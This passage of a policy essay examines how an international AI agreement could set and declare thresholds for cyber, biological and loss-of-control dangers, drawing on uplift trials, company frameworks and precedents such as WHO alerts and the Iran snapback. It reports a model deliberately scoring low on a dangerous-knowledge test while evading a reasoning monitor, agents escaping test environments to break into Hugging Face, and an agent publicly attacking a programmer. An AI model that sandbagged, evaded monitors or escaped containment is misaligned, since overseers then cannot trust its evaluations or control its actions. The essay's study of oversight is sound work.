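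This objection is close to decisive against a clause that covers espionage. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal commercial secrets to benefit their companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, and American officials later accused China of breaking even this limited agreement. A clause that both countries would sign would probably have to exempt spying too, so it would not cover the 2025 campaign, the best-documented case of misuse so far.

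Destructive attacks are different, because governments have already accepted a rule against some of them. Also in 2015, a United Nations group that included American, Russian and Chinese experts agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. NotPetya followed two years later, so the rule did not stop a determined state. But the agreement suggests that governments will accept a limit on sabotage, though they would refuse one on spying.

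Governments would also find it easier to accept a trigger that doesn't name a culprit. Air accident investigations work this way. Under international rules, their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. But a government whose companies are behind could stage an anonymous AI attack to set off the trigger and halt the leaders. Applying the same limits to every signatory could reduce the benefit of doing this, though a state that expected to cheat on the limits might still try it.

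The objection is weakest against clauses for tests and for attacks that nobody ordered, because no government has to admit to an operation and none wants its own companies' models breaking into its banks. The reluctance would come from the companies instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to publish what they knew, but they might publish less if doing so could stop their training. METR acknowledges that it weighed a similar risk while drafting its report, that harsh treatment could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in.

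A duty to report, with heavier penalties for concealment than for the incident itself, would help but would not catch every incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, and a company can't report what its managers haven't understood. Victims should therefore be able to report attacks directly to whoever administers the agreement. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

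## A biological trigger: why waiting for an attack may be too late

After a serious cyber attack, governments could still restrain AI in time to prevent most later attacks. They may not get that chance after a biological attack. Serious biological attacks are rare, but a single contagious germ could kill millions. A trigger that requires "demonstrated misuse" may go off only after most of the harm has happened.

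Waiting for an attack reduces the loss that a pause can prevent. Suppose again that a pause costs 1 and the danger would cause a loss of 20, so the decision rule supports a pause when the probability of the danger is above 5%. If the loss would come from ten equal attacks, a government that pauses after the first can still prevent 18 of the 20, and its threshold rises only to 5.6%. If the first attack does 90% of the damage, pausing afterwards can prevent at most 2, and the threshold rises to 50%. The first attack would probably make a second seem more likely, so a pause might still be justified, but it would come too late for most of the victims.

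Negotiators also have fewer real cases to learn from in biology. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, so there is no known biological equivalent of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Health officials have experience with triggers. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls learning one night in 2023 that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. He advised against alerting the president, because officials had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed nothing unusual. That trigger works well for ordering vaccines, which still help once a disease is spreading, but restraints on AI would need an earlier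 trigger.

### A trial with 153 novices

One alternative is to measure uplift, or how much more a person achieves with AI than with other available tools. Karnofsky's weapons example relied on this idea, and researchers have since tested a harmless version of that example.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

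Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

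The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. Its planners had assumed that 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which would have been about 31 people instead of 4. But it could easily have missed a smaller effect that still mattered. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group would have finished, or nine or ten people. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such a difference, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need more than 600 participants. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. (Active Site is the organisation that ran the trial.)

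It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the real danger. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which a terrorist would struggle to obtain. But they worked alone for four hours a day and could not study at home, while a terrorist group could share the work and spend a year on it.

### What would count as crossing an uplift threshold?

Suppose a treaty had set its threshold at a doubling of success on a typical task. Whether this trial's result crossed that threshold would depend on who had the burden of proof and what they had to show.

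| The threshold is crossed if | Figure from the trial | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 1.4 | No |
| The whole 95% range is above 2 | Range starts at 0.74 | No |
| The 95% range does not exclude 2 | Range ends at 2.62 | Yes |

The third rule requires developers to show that their models are safe, which is harder with a small trial because the result has a wide range of uncertainty. Under the second rule, a small trial helps developers, so a treaty that used that rule would need to set a minimum number of trial participants. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to pay for small trials.

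A ratio can also be misleading. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance triples, but only two more people succeed for every thousand who try. An increase from 20% to 30% is a smaller ratio but adds 100 successes per thousand attempts. The number of extra successes matters more to potential victims, so a threshold in percentage points would be better. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), mentions 15 points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find.

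### Why the result ages quickly

The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. According to METR, four leading AI models came out during the trial. Developers have since released much more capable ones. A treaty that relied on the trial today would regulate these models using evidence about their predecessors.

How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help much, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. But researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could remove that obstacle. Users may also get better at using them, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

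Computer-based tests are quicker but can produce very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. That would cross a threshold of two under any of the three rules. Testers can repeat these tests for every new model, but the results probably overstate the practical danger because laboratory work takes more than knowing the right answer.

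An agreement could use both computer tests and laboratory trials. A high score on the tests would oblige developers to strengthen their safeguards and governments to start a trial, and stronger limits would depend on the trial's result. METR's author suggests running such trials every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is trivial for a government, though he warns that skilled staff are harder to find than money. He also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

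### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping novices make known weapons and helping experts create new ones. The table shows how they classify GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026; Anthropic, 2026).

| Company | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices. Applied as a precaution | "Critical": helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people. Not reached |
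| Anthropic | "CB-1": significant help for people with a basic technical background. Treated as reached | "CB-2": could stand in for the rare expertise that new weapons require. Not reached |

Companies were already making these classifications in 2025. In June OpenAI still placed its o3 model below High, according to BGR, but the next month it applied the High safeguards to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 in May for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the Hong trial, so the trial offers a rare check on a company's precaution. The results are consistent with both no uplift and a doubling, so they don't show whether the precaution was a false alarm. Filters are a small burden compared with an epidemic, so they were still a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but a long pause would have been much harder to justify.

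Bill Gates has since warned that AI crossed a threshold for biological attacks in 2026. Panjabi agrees, but notes that nothing followed because nobody had decided in advance what should happen when it was crossed. The companies' frameworks do specify a response, which is to add safeguards and keep selling the model, but governments have not agreed on one.

### Who judges, and who can check

As with their other thresholds, the companies choose the tests and judge the results themselves. OpenAI uses four tests for High, and Astra exceeded the company's cut-off on three. On one of these, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory problems, Astra scored 63%, below the cut-off of 80%. But it refused to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Counting them this way is sensible because it avoids underestimating a model, but a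 government that wanted its own company's model to stay below the cut-off could count refusals as failures.

A model can also deliberately score below its ability. Astra's accuracy on a separate test of dangerous knowledge fell from 85% to 69% when OpenAI instructed it to do badly. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Treaty inspectors would therefore need to control the instructions a model receives as well as the test questions.

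Whether a model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, can depend heavily on wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 once focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic then judged that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but still placed it below CB-2. That finding might have been enough to cross the threshold under the older wording. ConductAtlas is a third-party record of changes to companies' terms, so its summary is weak evidence of what Anthropic intended.

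Outsiders can check little of this. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was below CB-2, but had to rely on public evidence and called for third-party tests. The voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies have signed also calls for independent assessments, but Panjabi notes that companies still largely decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might become an outside tester. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies pay in full, they will provide two-thirds of the lab's money, so a treaty body that relied on its findings would want governments to fund the testing.

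### Proving an attack, and proving AI's part in it

After an outbreak, investigators would have to establish whether someone released the germ deliberately and, separately, whether AI helped.

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Officials at first suggested that the earliest known victim might have caught the disease naturally, but the letters soon showed that the release was deliberate. Finding the sender took much longer. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist it eventually cleared, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In August 2008 prosecutors named Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had killed himself days earlier, so no court tested their case. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone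 could not prove where the anthrax came from.

Without a letter to reveal it, even a deliberate release may look natural. In 1984, members of a religious movement in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the truth emerged a year later, after the movement's leader accused his former aides.

The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that most of the evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested. Few serious investigators think anyone released the virus on purpose. A treaty trigger that required agreement on the origin would have remained unmet since 2020, and a government that wanted to hide the origin could delay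 the trigger indefinitely by withholding records.

Proof that a release was deliberate would still give little indication of whether AI was involved. If a chatbot helped an attacker make a known germ, the germ would carry no sign of that help. Signs of engineering would not prove AI was involved either, because experts could alter a germ without it. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Radical Numerics, a start-up, claims its model can identify AI-engineered pathogens. The outlet also cites a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that AI could design agents that evade existing attribution methods.

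The best evidence that AI contributed to an attack would probably be on the attacker's computer or in a developer's logs, and investigators can't search either until they have identified a suspect. An agreement could at least require developers to preserve their logs after any outbreak of suspicious origin, without waiting for anyone to declare a health emergency or name a culprit. This would be a small burden if the outbreak proved natural.

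### Plots, orders and blocked requests

A foiled plot is the most convincing early signal. Police who arrest a suspect can examine computers and equipment, so they may be able to show what the person intended and how much AI helped. In 2018 a tip about online purchases led German police to arrest a man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin. But the authorities can miss a failed attack. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from its building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, nobody caught the disease, and the authorities learned what had happened only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground two years later.

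Companies that make DNA to order could detect suspicious orders before an attack by checking whether a requested sequence resembles a dangerous germ and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The United States has issued new rules on such orders, though Panjabi notes that a Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January. National rules don't bind suppliers abroad, so common screening standards are an obvious subject for an international agreement.

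Panjabi proposes three triggers, each with an action attached: an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve problems that once needed an expert, and proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. His list is a good start, but several of the actions would have to be taken before the triggers occur. For example, he pairs the order with watermarking and tracing tools, but without those tools a supplier may not know that AI generated the sequence.

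Blocked requests to AI models are the earliest warning sign and the hardest to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). One was studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals, which also matters for preventing pandemics. Anthropic banned the accounts, but showing that research could have supported weapons falls well short of demonstrating misuse.

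Counting blocked requests would not solve this. The number rises when a company gains users or makes its filters stricter, and OpenAI attributes much of Astra's higher refusal rate on some of its biology tests to safety training. The number could fall because attackers had moved to open-weight models. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* says that treating ordinary research as suspicious could push scientists towards less accountable tools.

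Officials would learn more by matching flagged DNA orders with blocked AI requests. Suppose that one DNA order in a million is malicious, and that screening a million orders flags the malicious one along with 1,000 harmless ones. A flagged order then has about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If AI companies had also blocked requests from half of malicious customers but only one in 500 of the harmless customers flagged, a customer with both signals would have a 20% chance of being malicious (0.5 divided by 2.5). But biologists who order unusual DNA are also likely to ask AI unusual questions. If one in 20 of the harmless customers had been blocked, the chance would be only about 1%. That would justify phoning the customer's laboratory before sending the DNA, but it would fall far short of justifying restraints on AI development.

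## Who declares that a threshold is crossed: health alarms, the Iran snapback and AI incidents

A suspicious DNA order or an unexplained outbreak leads to no official response until someone with authority decides that it crosses a threshold. Governments have assigned that decision in very different ways. At the World Health Organization (WHO), one official makes it. The World Bank's pandemic bonds used a formula. Any one of several governments could, on its own, trigger the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran.

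| | WHO health emergency | Pandemic bonds | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | An extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a joint response | Fixed numbers for deaths, spread and growth | "Significant non-performance" of the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Who decides | WHO's Director-General, after hearing a committee | A modelling firm that applies the formula | Any government still in the deal |
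| How fast | No deadline | At least 12 weeks after the outbreak starts | 30 days after a government gives notice |
| What follows automatically | Nothing binding | Money for poor countries | UN sanctions return |

### The Director-General's discretion

Under the International Health Regulations, which cover almost every country, national health officials make the first assessment of an unusual event. They answer four questions: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO, and the text published by the Council of the EU gives it 24 hours from the assessment to do so. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*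 also lists four diseases that governments must report without answering the questions: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype.

These questions determine only whether WHO learns of the event. The Director-General then decides whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern", as shown in a chart by PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. A committee drawn from a standing roster of experts advises the Director-General, who may reject the advice. The main consequence of a declaration is a set of temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, and governments are free to ignore them.

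WHO was very late to declare the 2014 Ebola epidemic an emergency. It announced an outbreak in Guinea on 23 March, and by the end of that month the disease had reached Liberia. In June Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with staff in the region, warned that the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first announcement. By then countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people.

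The four questions did not cause the delay, since a serious and unusual disease had crossed a border within days. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials discussed a declaration in June but worried that it would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Those are legitimate concerns for a diplomat, but they are irrelevant to how dangerous the disease was. An official deciding whether to declare an AI emergency would face the same temptation to delay, with much larger economies at stake.

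Discretion can also speed up a declaration. In July 2022 the committee's members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox by nine to six, but Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. A majority vote would have prevented the declaration, so the result of a trigger that relies on judgment depends a good deal on who holds the post.

A panel that reviewed the Ebola response in 2015 wanted WHO to be able to raise an intermediate alert without declaring a full emergency. Governments instead added a higher level. Amendments they adopted in 2024 allow the Director-General to declare a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest alert level. The event must already qualify as an international emergency and require rapid international action. It must also be spreading widely, overwhelming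 health systems and causing substantial disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these.

The phrase "at high risk" is useful because it lets the Director-General act before the damage is visible. The new level might also have helped with Covid-19. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the regulations. The new level would not have helped with Ebola in 2014, when the difficulty was getting anyone to declare the lower one.

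The amendments also show how a treaty can provide for its own revision. South Centre (2025), a research organisation run by developing countries, explains that they became binding on 19 September 2025 for every member that had not rejected them or entered a reservation by July. A new treaty, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement could revise its tests every year in the same way. But the United States rejected the amendments, although it had started the process itself, as Burci (2026) recalls in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. Treating silence as consent avoids years of ratification, but it does not stop a large country from opting out.

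### A formula that paid late

After the Ebola epidemic, the World Bank wanted outbreak funding that would arrive without anyone having to appeal for it. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million through similar contracts. Investors earned interest of up to 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate. In exchange, some or all of their money would go to poor countries if an outbreak met conditions written into the contract.

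The full payment for a coronavirus could be made only if at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began. The disease also had to have killed 2,500 people, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases in the eligible countries still had to be growing at a rate that passed a statistical test. AIR Worldwide, a firm that models disasters for insurers, did the calculation from official reports.

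Covid-19 met the conditions for deaths and spread long before the bonds paid. The 12 weeks ran until late March 2020, and the growth condition was still unmet when it was calculated in early April. In mid-April, about eleven weeks after WHO's declaration, AIR Worldwide confirmed that the outbreak met every condition. More than 150,000 people had died by then. The bonds and contracts released about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of $3 million each.

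The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, although it killed more than 2,200 people. The bonds required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a handful of people died in neighbouring Uganda. But the World Bank sent some help from a separate cash fund with looser rules.

The conditions were strict because investors stood to lose money. They would not have bought a bond whose payout depended on the opinion of an official under pressure to help, and the formula left little to dispute once the data were in. Each extra condition also made a payout less likely and therefore cheaper to insure. If a $100 million payout has a 5% chance in a given year, investors need at least $5 million a year to cover their expected loss, and at 20% they need at least $20 million. The donors who financed the scheme could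 have bought an earlier trigger, but they would have paid for more false alarms.

Waiting is particularly harmful when a danger grows exponentially. An outbreak of 100 cases becomes one of 6,400 in 12 weeks if cases double every two weeks, and one of 409,600 if they double every week. The money might have paid for tracing the first 100 patients' contacts, but it would have made little difference to an outbreak of 409,600. The formula also depended on confirmed cases and deaths, which are lowest where there are few tests, so the countries that most needed money were the least able to prove their need.

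The World Bank dropped its plans for a second set of bonds in 2020. AI companies that could lose billions from a halt would bargain over a treaty's conditions much as the investors in the first set did. They would ask for confirmed harm, in several countries, over a minimum period. Each condition would sound like a reasonable safeguard against false alarms, but together they could produce a tripwire that nobody disputes and that goes off too late to be useful.

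### Reversing the vote on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Western negotiators worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would protect it with a veto in the Security Council. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, therefore had the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief rather than on whether to restore the sanctions.

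Any government in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief, and if no other member proposed one, its president had to. The resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. If it failed, the old sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days, so no permanent member could use its veto to block them.

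Changing the default can matter more than changing the threshold. Suppose five governments must decide on a limit to AI training, and each independently has a 30% chance of wanting to block it. If the limit needs all five to agree, it takes effect 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but with the same opinions and a rule that it takes effect unless all five agree to stop it, that rises to 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵). The second rule would, however, let a limit take effect as easily when the case for it is weak as when it is strong.

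The United States was the first to try to use the snapback, in August 2020. It had left the nuclear deal two years earlier, and thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members said it no longer had the right to do so. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government treated them as in force. A rule that lets any participant declare that a threshold has been crossed has to define who is still a participant.

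Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the nuclear deal. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions relief won only four votes, too few to pass even without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four. The sanctions returned on 28 September, as Resolution 2231 prescribed. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enriching uranium.

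Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. They argued that the three European countries had broken their promises under the deal, chiefly on economic relief, and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that Iran had exceeded the limits for years and that they had started that procedure in January 2020. The Europeans have the better case on the wording of the resolution, since it requires only that a participant believes there is a serious breach. But a voting rule that stops governments from vetoing a measure can't make them enforce it. Russia and China don't regard the restored sanctions as binding, and sanctions that two of the world's largest economies ignore are weaker than those Iran faced before 2015.

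The 30-day clock also makes the mechanism look faster than it was. Iran first exceeded the agreed stock of enriched uranium in July 2019, about six years before the Europeans gave notice. They waited partly because the mechanism could only restore all the sanctions at once, which would probably end the deal. They finally acted because their right to use it would lapse on 18 October 2025. An AI agreement with milder first steps would give governments less reason to wait. It should also avoid an expiry date that forces them to either use a trigger in the middle of negotiations or lose it.

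### An escalation test for AI

No international body has the power to declare an AI emergency. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a test that such a body could apply. They compared the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, with alarm systems in health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. They kept eight of 27 possible considerations and arranged them as steps for an assessor to follow in order.

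| Step | What the assessor asks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI one of the causes? | A confident no ends the process; a doubtful case stays in while others investigate |
| 2 | Is this kind of system covered? | The proposal excludes no field |
| 3 | Does an immediate trigger apply? | If yes, escalate |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If yes, assess them together |
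| 5 | Is the harm of a recognised kind, and at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If yes, escalate |
| 6 | Is it spreading across borders in a way that one country can't handle? | Escalate or alert, depending on the details |
| 7 | Is some of the harm permanent, with consequences abroad? | If yes, escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could happen with other developers' systems? | If yes, alert; if no, discard |

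To escalate means to call for an international response, while an alert shares information or offers help. The test covers how to declare that a tripwire has been crossed, but not what governments should do after escalation.

Step 3 is the most interesting for an alignment agreement because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. An assessor escalates at once if an AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a model that could be seriously misused and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained, or if the developer can't confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down. This list resembles WHO's list of four diseases.

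Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* why the theft of model weights needs a fast response. The developer may notice the theft but can't see what the thieves do with the weights, and by the time someone else sees the damage it may be too late to intervene. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the developer then has 15 days to report it. By comparison, a health ministry that finds a single case of smallpox has 24 hours to report it.

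The test also borrows a practice from health officials, who may report an event before confirming its cause. At step 1, AI only needs to have been somewhere in the chain of causes, and the assessor records high, medium or low confidence. Gomez and colleagues considered asking about the attacker's intentions but decided against it because investigators rarely know them early on. Leaving out that question would have spared a panel much of the argument over whether anyone had "misused" OpenAI's agents in July.

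Step 4 deals with harms that look small one at a time. The assessor adds up incidents that occurred within about 30 days if they share a technical cause, such as the same model. The window is 60 days for incidents in a similar setting, such as companion chatbots. It is 90 days when different companies' models show the same behaviour, because reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate.

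At step 7 the assessor has to guess how much of the damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues define D as the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). If the first reports fit any value from 0.1 to 0.8, the assessor uses 0.8 and lowers it if later reports show less permanent damage. This is sensible for a danger that may not allow a second chance. But step 7 requires only that *some* of the harm be permanent, and a single death would meet that requirement, so in practice the outcome depends on how the assessor judges the consequences abroad.

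### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied their test to ten documented cases.

| Incident | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Escalate | Severity |
| Sexual images of real people made with xAI's Grok without their consent, 2026 | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users, from 2025 | Escalate | Spread across borders, with deaths |
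| Russian influence campaign, 2024–26 | Escalate | Severity of the linked incidents together |
| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data, from 2024 | Escalate | Severity of the linked incidents together |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code, 2026 | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
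| Alleged ricin plot in India, 2025 | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems, 2024 | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in British Columbia, 2026 | Discard | AI not a cause |

The Moltbook result shows why the last step is useful. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to handle money. The company closed the gap within hours, so the actual harm was slight. A test based only on actual harm would have excluded the case, even though criminals could have caused losses at level 4 or 5 and other platforms may have the same weakness.

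The discarded cases are less reassuring. The targeting systems would probably have scored 5 for severity, the highest in the set. Gomez and colleagues write at step 2 that they exclude no field, yet they discarded this case because it was military. They suggest that such incidents might at least go to another body. A treaty would have to resolve that contradiction. Governments would probably insist on a military exemption, and each would then have a reason to describe an embarrassing incident as military.

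In the ricin case, police had arrested a doctor and seized chemicals, but no public evidence showed whether he had used AI. Under the rule at step 1, a doubtful case should stay in the process while someone looks for the evidence. The researchers discarded it anyway, and ask whether the test needs a "hold for investigation" status. It clearly does, because if AI had helped, the plot would have met an immediate trigger, and only the Indian authorities and the AI company could have found out.

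OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the person who later carried out the shooting in British Columbia, but the company reportedly did not alert the police. The result follows from the rules, since AI did not cause the attack, but it leaves open whether an agreement should treat a developer's failure to pass on a warning as a separate incident.

Psychological harm was the hardest to score. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT, but this doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused them. The severity scale has no good category for such harm. Gomez and colleagues rate it level 3 in each category, below the threshold, in their discussion, but give the combined incidents a 4 in their summary of results. If one team can give the same case two different scores, assessors from rival governments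 will often disagree too.

A continuing harm will also keep the alarm on permanently, which makes it useless. Once an assessor has found that chatbots are harming people in many countries, step 6 will produce the same result every week. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses rise above an agreed level. Doing this for AI requires a normal rate of harm for comparison, but companies currently define and measure the harm in different ways.

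A 30- or 90-day window would have closed before anyone connected the separate incidents in the Russian campaign, which intelligence services, journalists and media researchers did months or years later. Three of the four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. The test has no provision for reopening a closed window. One would be easy to add, but the evidence would still have to come from agencies that dislike sharing it.

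None of the ten cases met an immediate trigger, so the part of the test that matters most for a catastrophe is illustrated only by invented variations, such as a ricin plot in which AI did help. The assessors were also applying their own rules without time pressure, and they accept that others might decide differently. The exercise is therefore useful for finding gaps but provides weak evidence of reliability.

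The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, three months after the paper, is a test case for the loss-of-control trigger. For four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, nobody knew which developer to ask whether it could shut the agents down. An assessor could treat an unknown developer as a failure to confirm control and escalate at once, which would have been right in this case. But more than a third of recent entries in the largest public database of AI incidents have no known developer, and most of those are nothing like an attack by runaway agents. The trigger therefore needs a second condition, such as that the system is still active and has broken into someone else's computers.

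### Which decisions to automate

An automatic trigger is suitable when a danger develops faster than a committee can act and the response is brief. In 2010 automated trading briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares within 15 minutes. Exchanges now automatically pause trading for 15 minutes when the main index falls 7%, which happened four times in March 2020. An unnecessary pause would have done little harm, because investors could soon trade again.

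Some responses to an AI alarm are similarly easy to carry out. A treaty could require developers to preserve their logs, tell the other signatories what they know and keep the model involved off the internet for a few days. These requirements could apply automatically when a simple fact is established, such as a confirmed theft of model weights.

By contrast, the conditions for a months-long limit on training can't all be numerical. Nobody can list in advance all the ways AI might become dangerous, and a long list of numerical conditions can delay action, as it did with the pandemic bonds. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed, but the agreement can still automate what happens if the judges or governments do nothing. For example, if a panel finds that a threshold has probably been crossed, the limit could begin 30 days later unless a large majority of signatories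 votes against it.

A country can undermine rules of this kind by blocking appointments. Since 1995, rulings in trade disputes at the World Trade Organization have taken effect unless every member agrees to reject them, which makes it nearly impossible for a losing country to block one directly. The United States instead blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. A losing government can now keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that can't be heard. An AI agreement should therefore let panel members stay until their successors arrive, or name replacements in advance.

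### Who could judge AI

AI developers have the best information about their systems and the strongest reasons to play it down. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for the problem that early signs of danger are visible almost only to the companies, and not to the people who could assess the resulting harm. Developers should therefore have to report what they see, and someone else should decide whether a threshold has been crossed. National testing bodies such as Britain's AISI have the skill to do this, but China would hardly accept a British finding that led to limits on Chinese companies, and the same is true in reverse. The scientific panel on AI that the United Nations decided to create in 2025 has the task of summarising evidence, with no power to declare a threshold crossed.

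Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report what they measure at nuclear sites, and a separate board of 35 governments decides what the measurements mean. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Few governments disputed the inspectors' figures on enriched uranium. But Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States joined in later that month, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. The inspectors could no longer monitor much of Iran's nuclear programme just when monitoring mattered most. Inspectors of AI companies could also lose access if their findings led straight to heavy penalties, so the agreement should treat a refusal of access as a trigger in itself.

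Measuring AI is also harder than weighing uranium, because a model's score depends heavily on how the testers run the test. The inspectors would therefore have to make judgements about how to test a model before the panel made any of its own.

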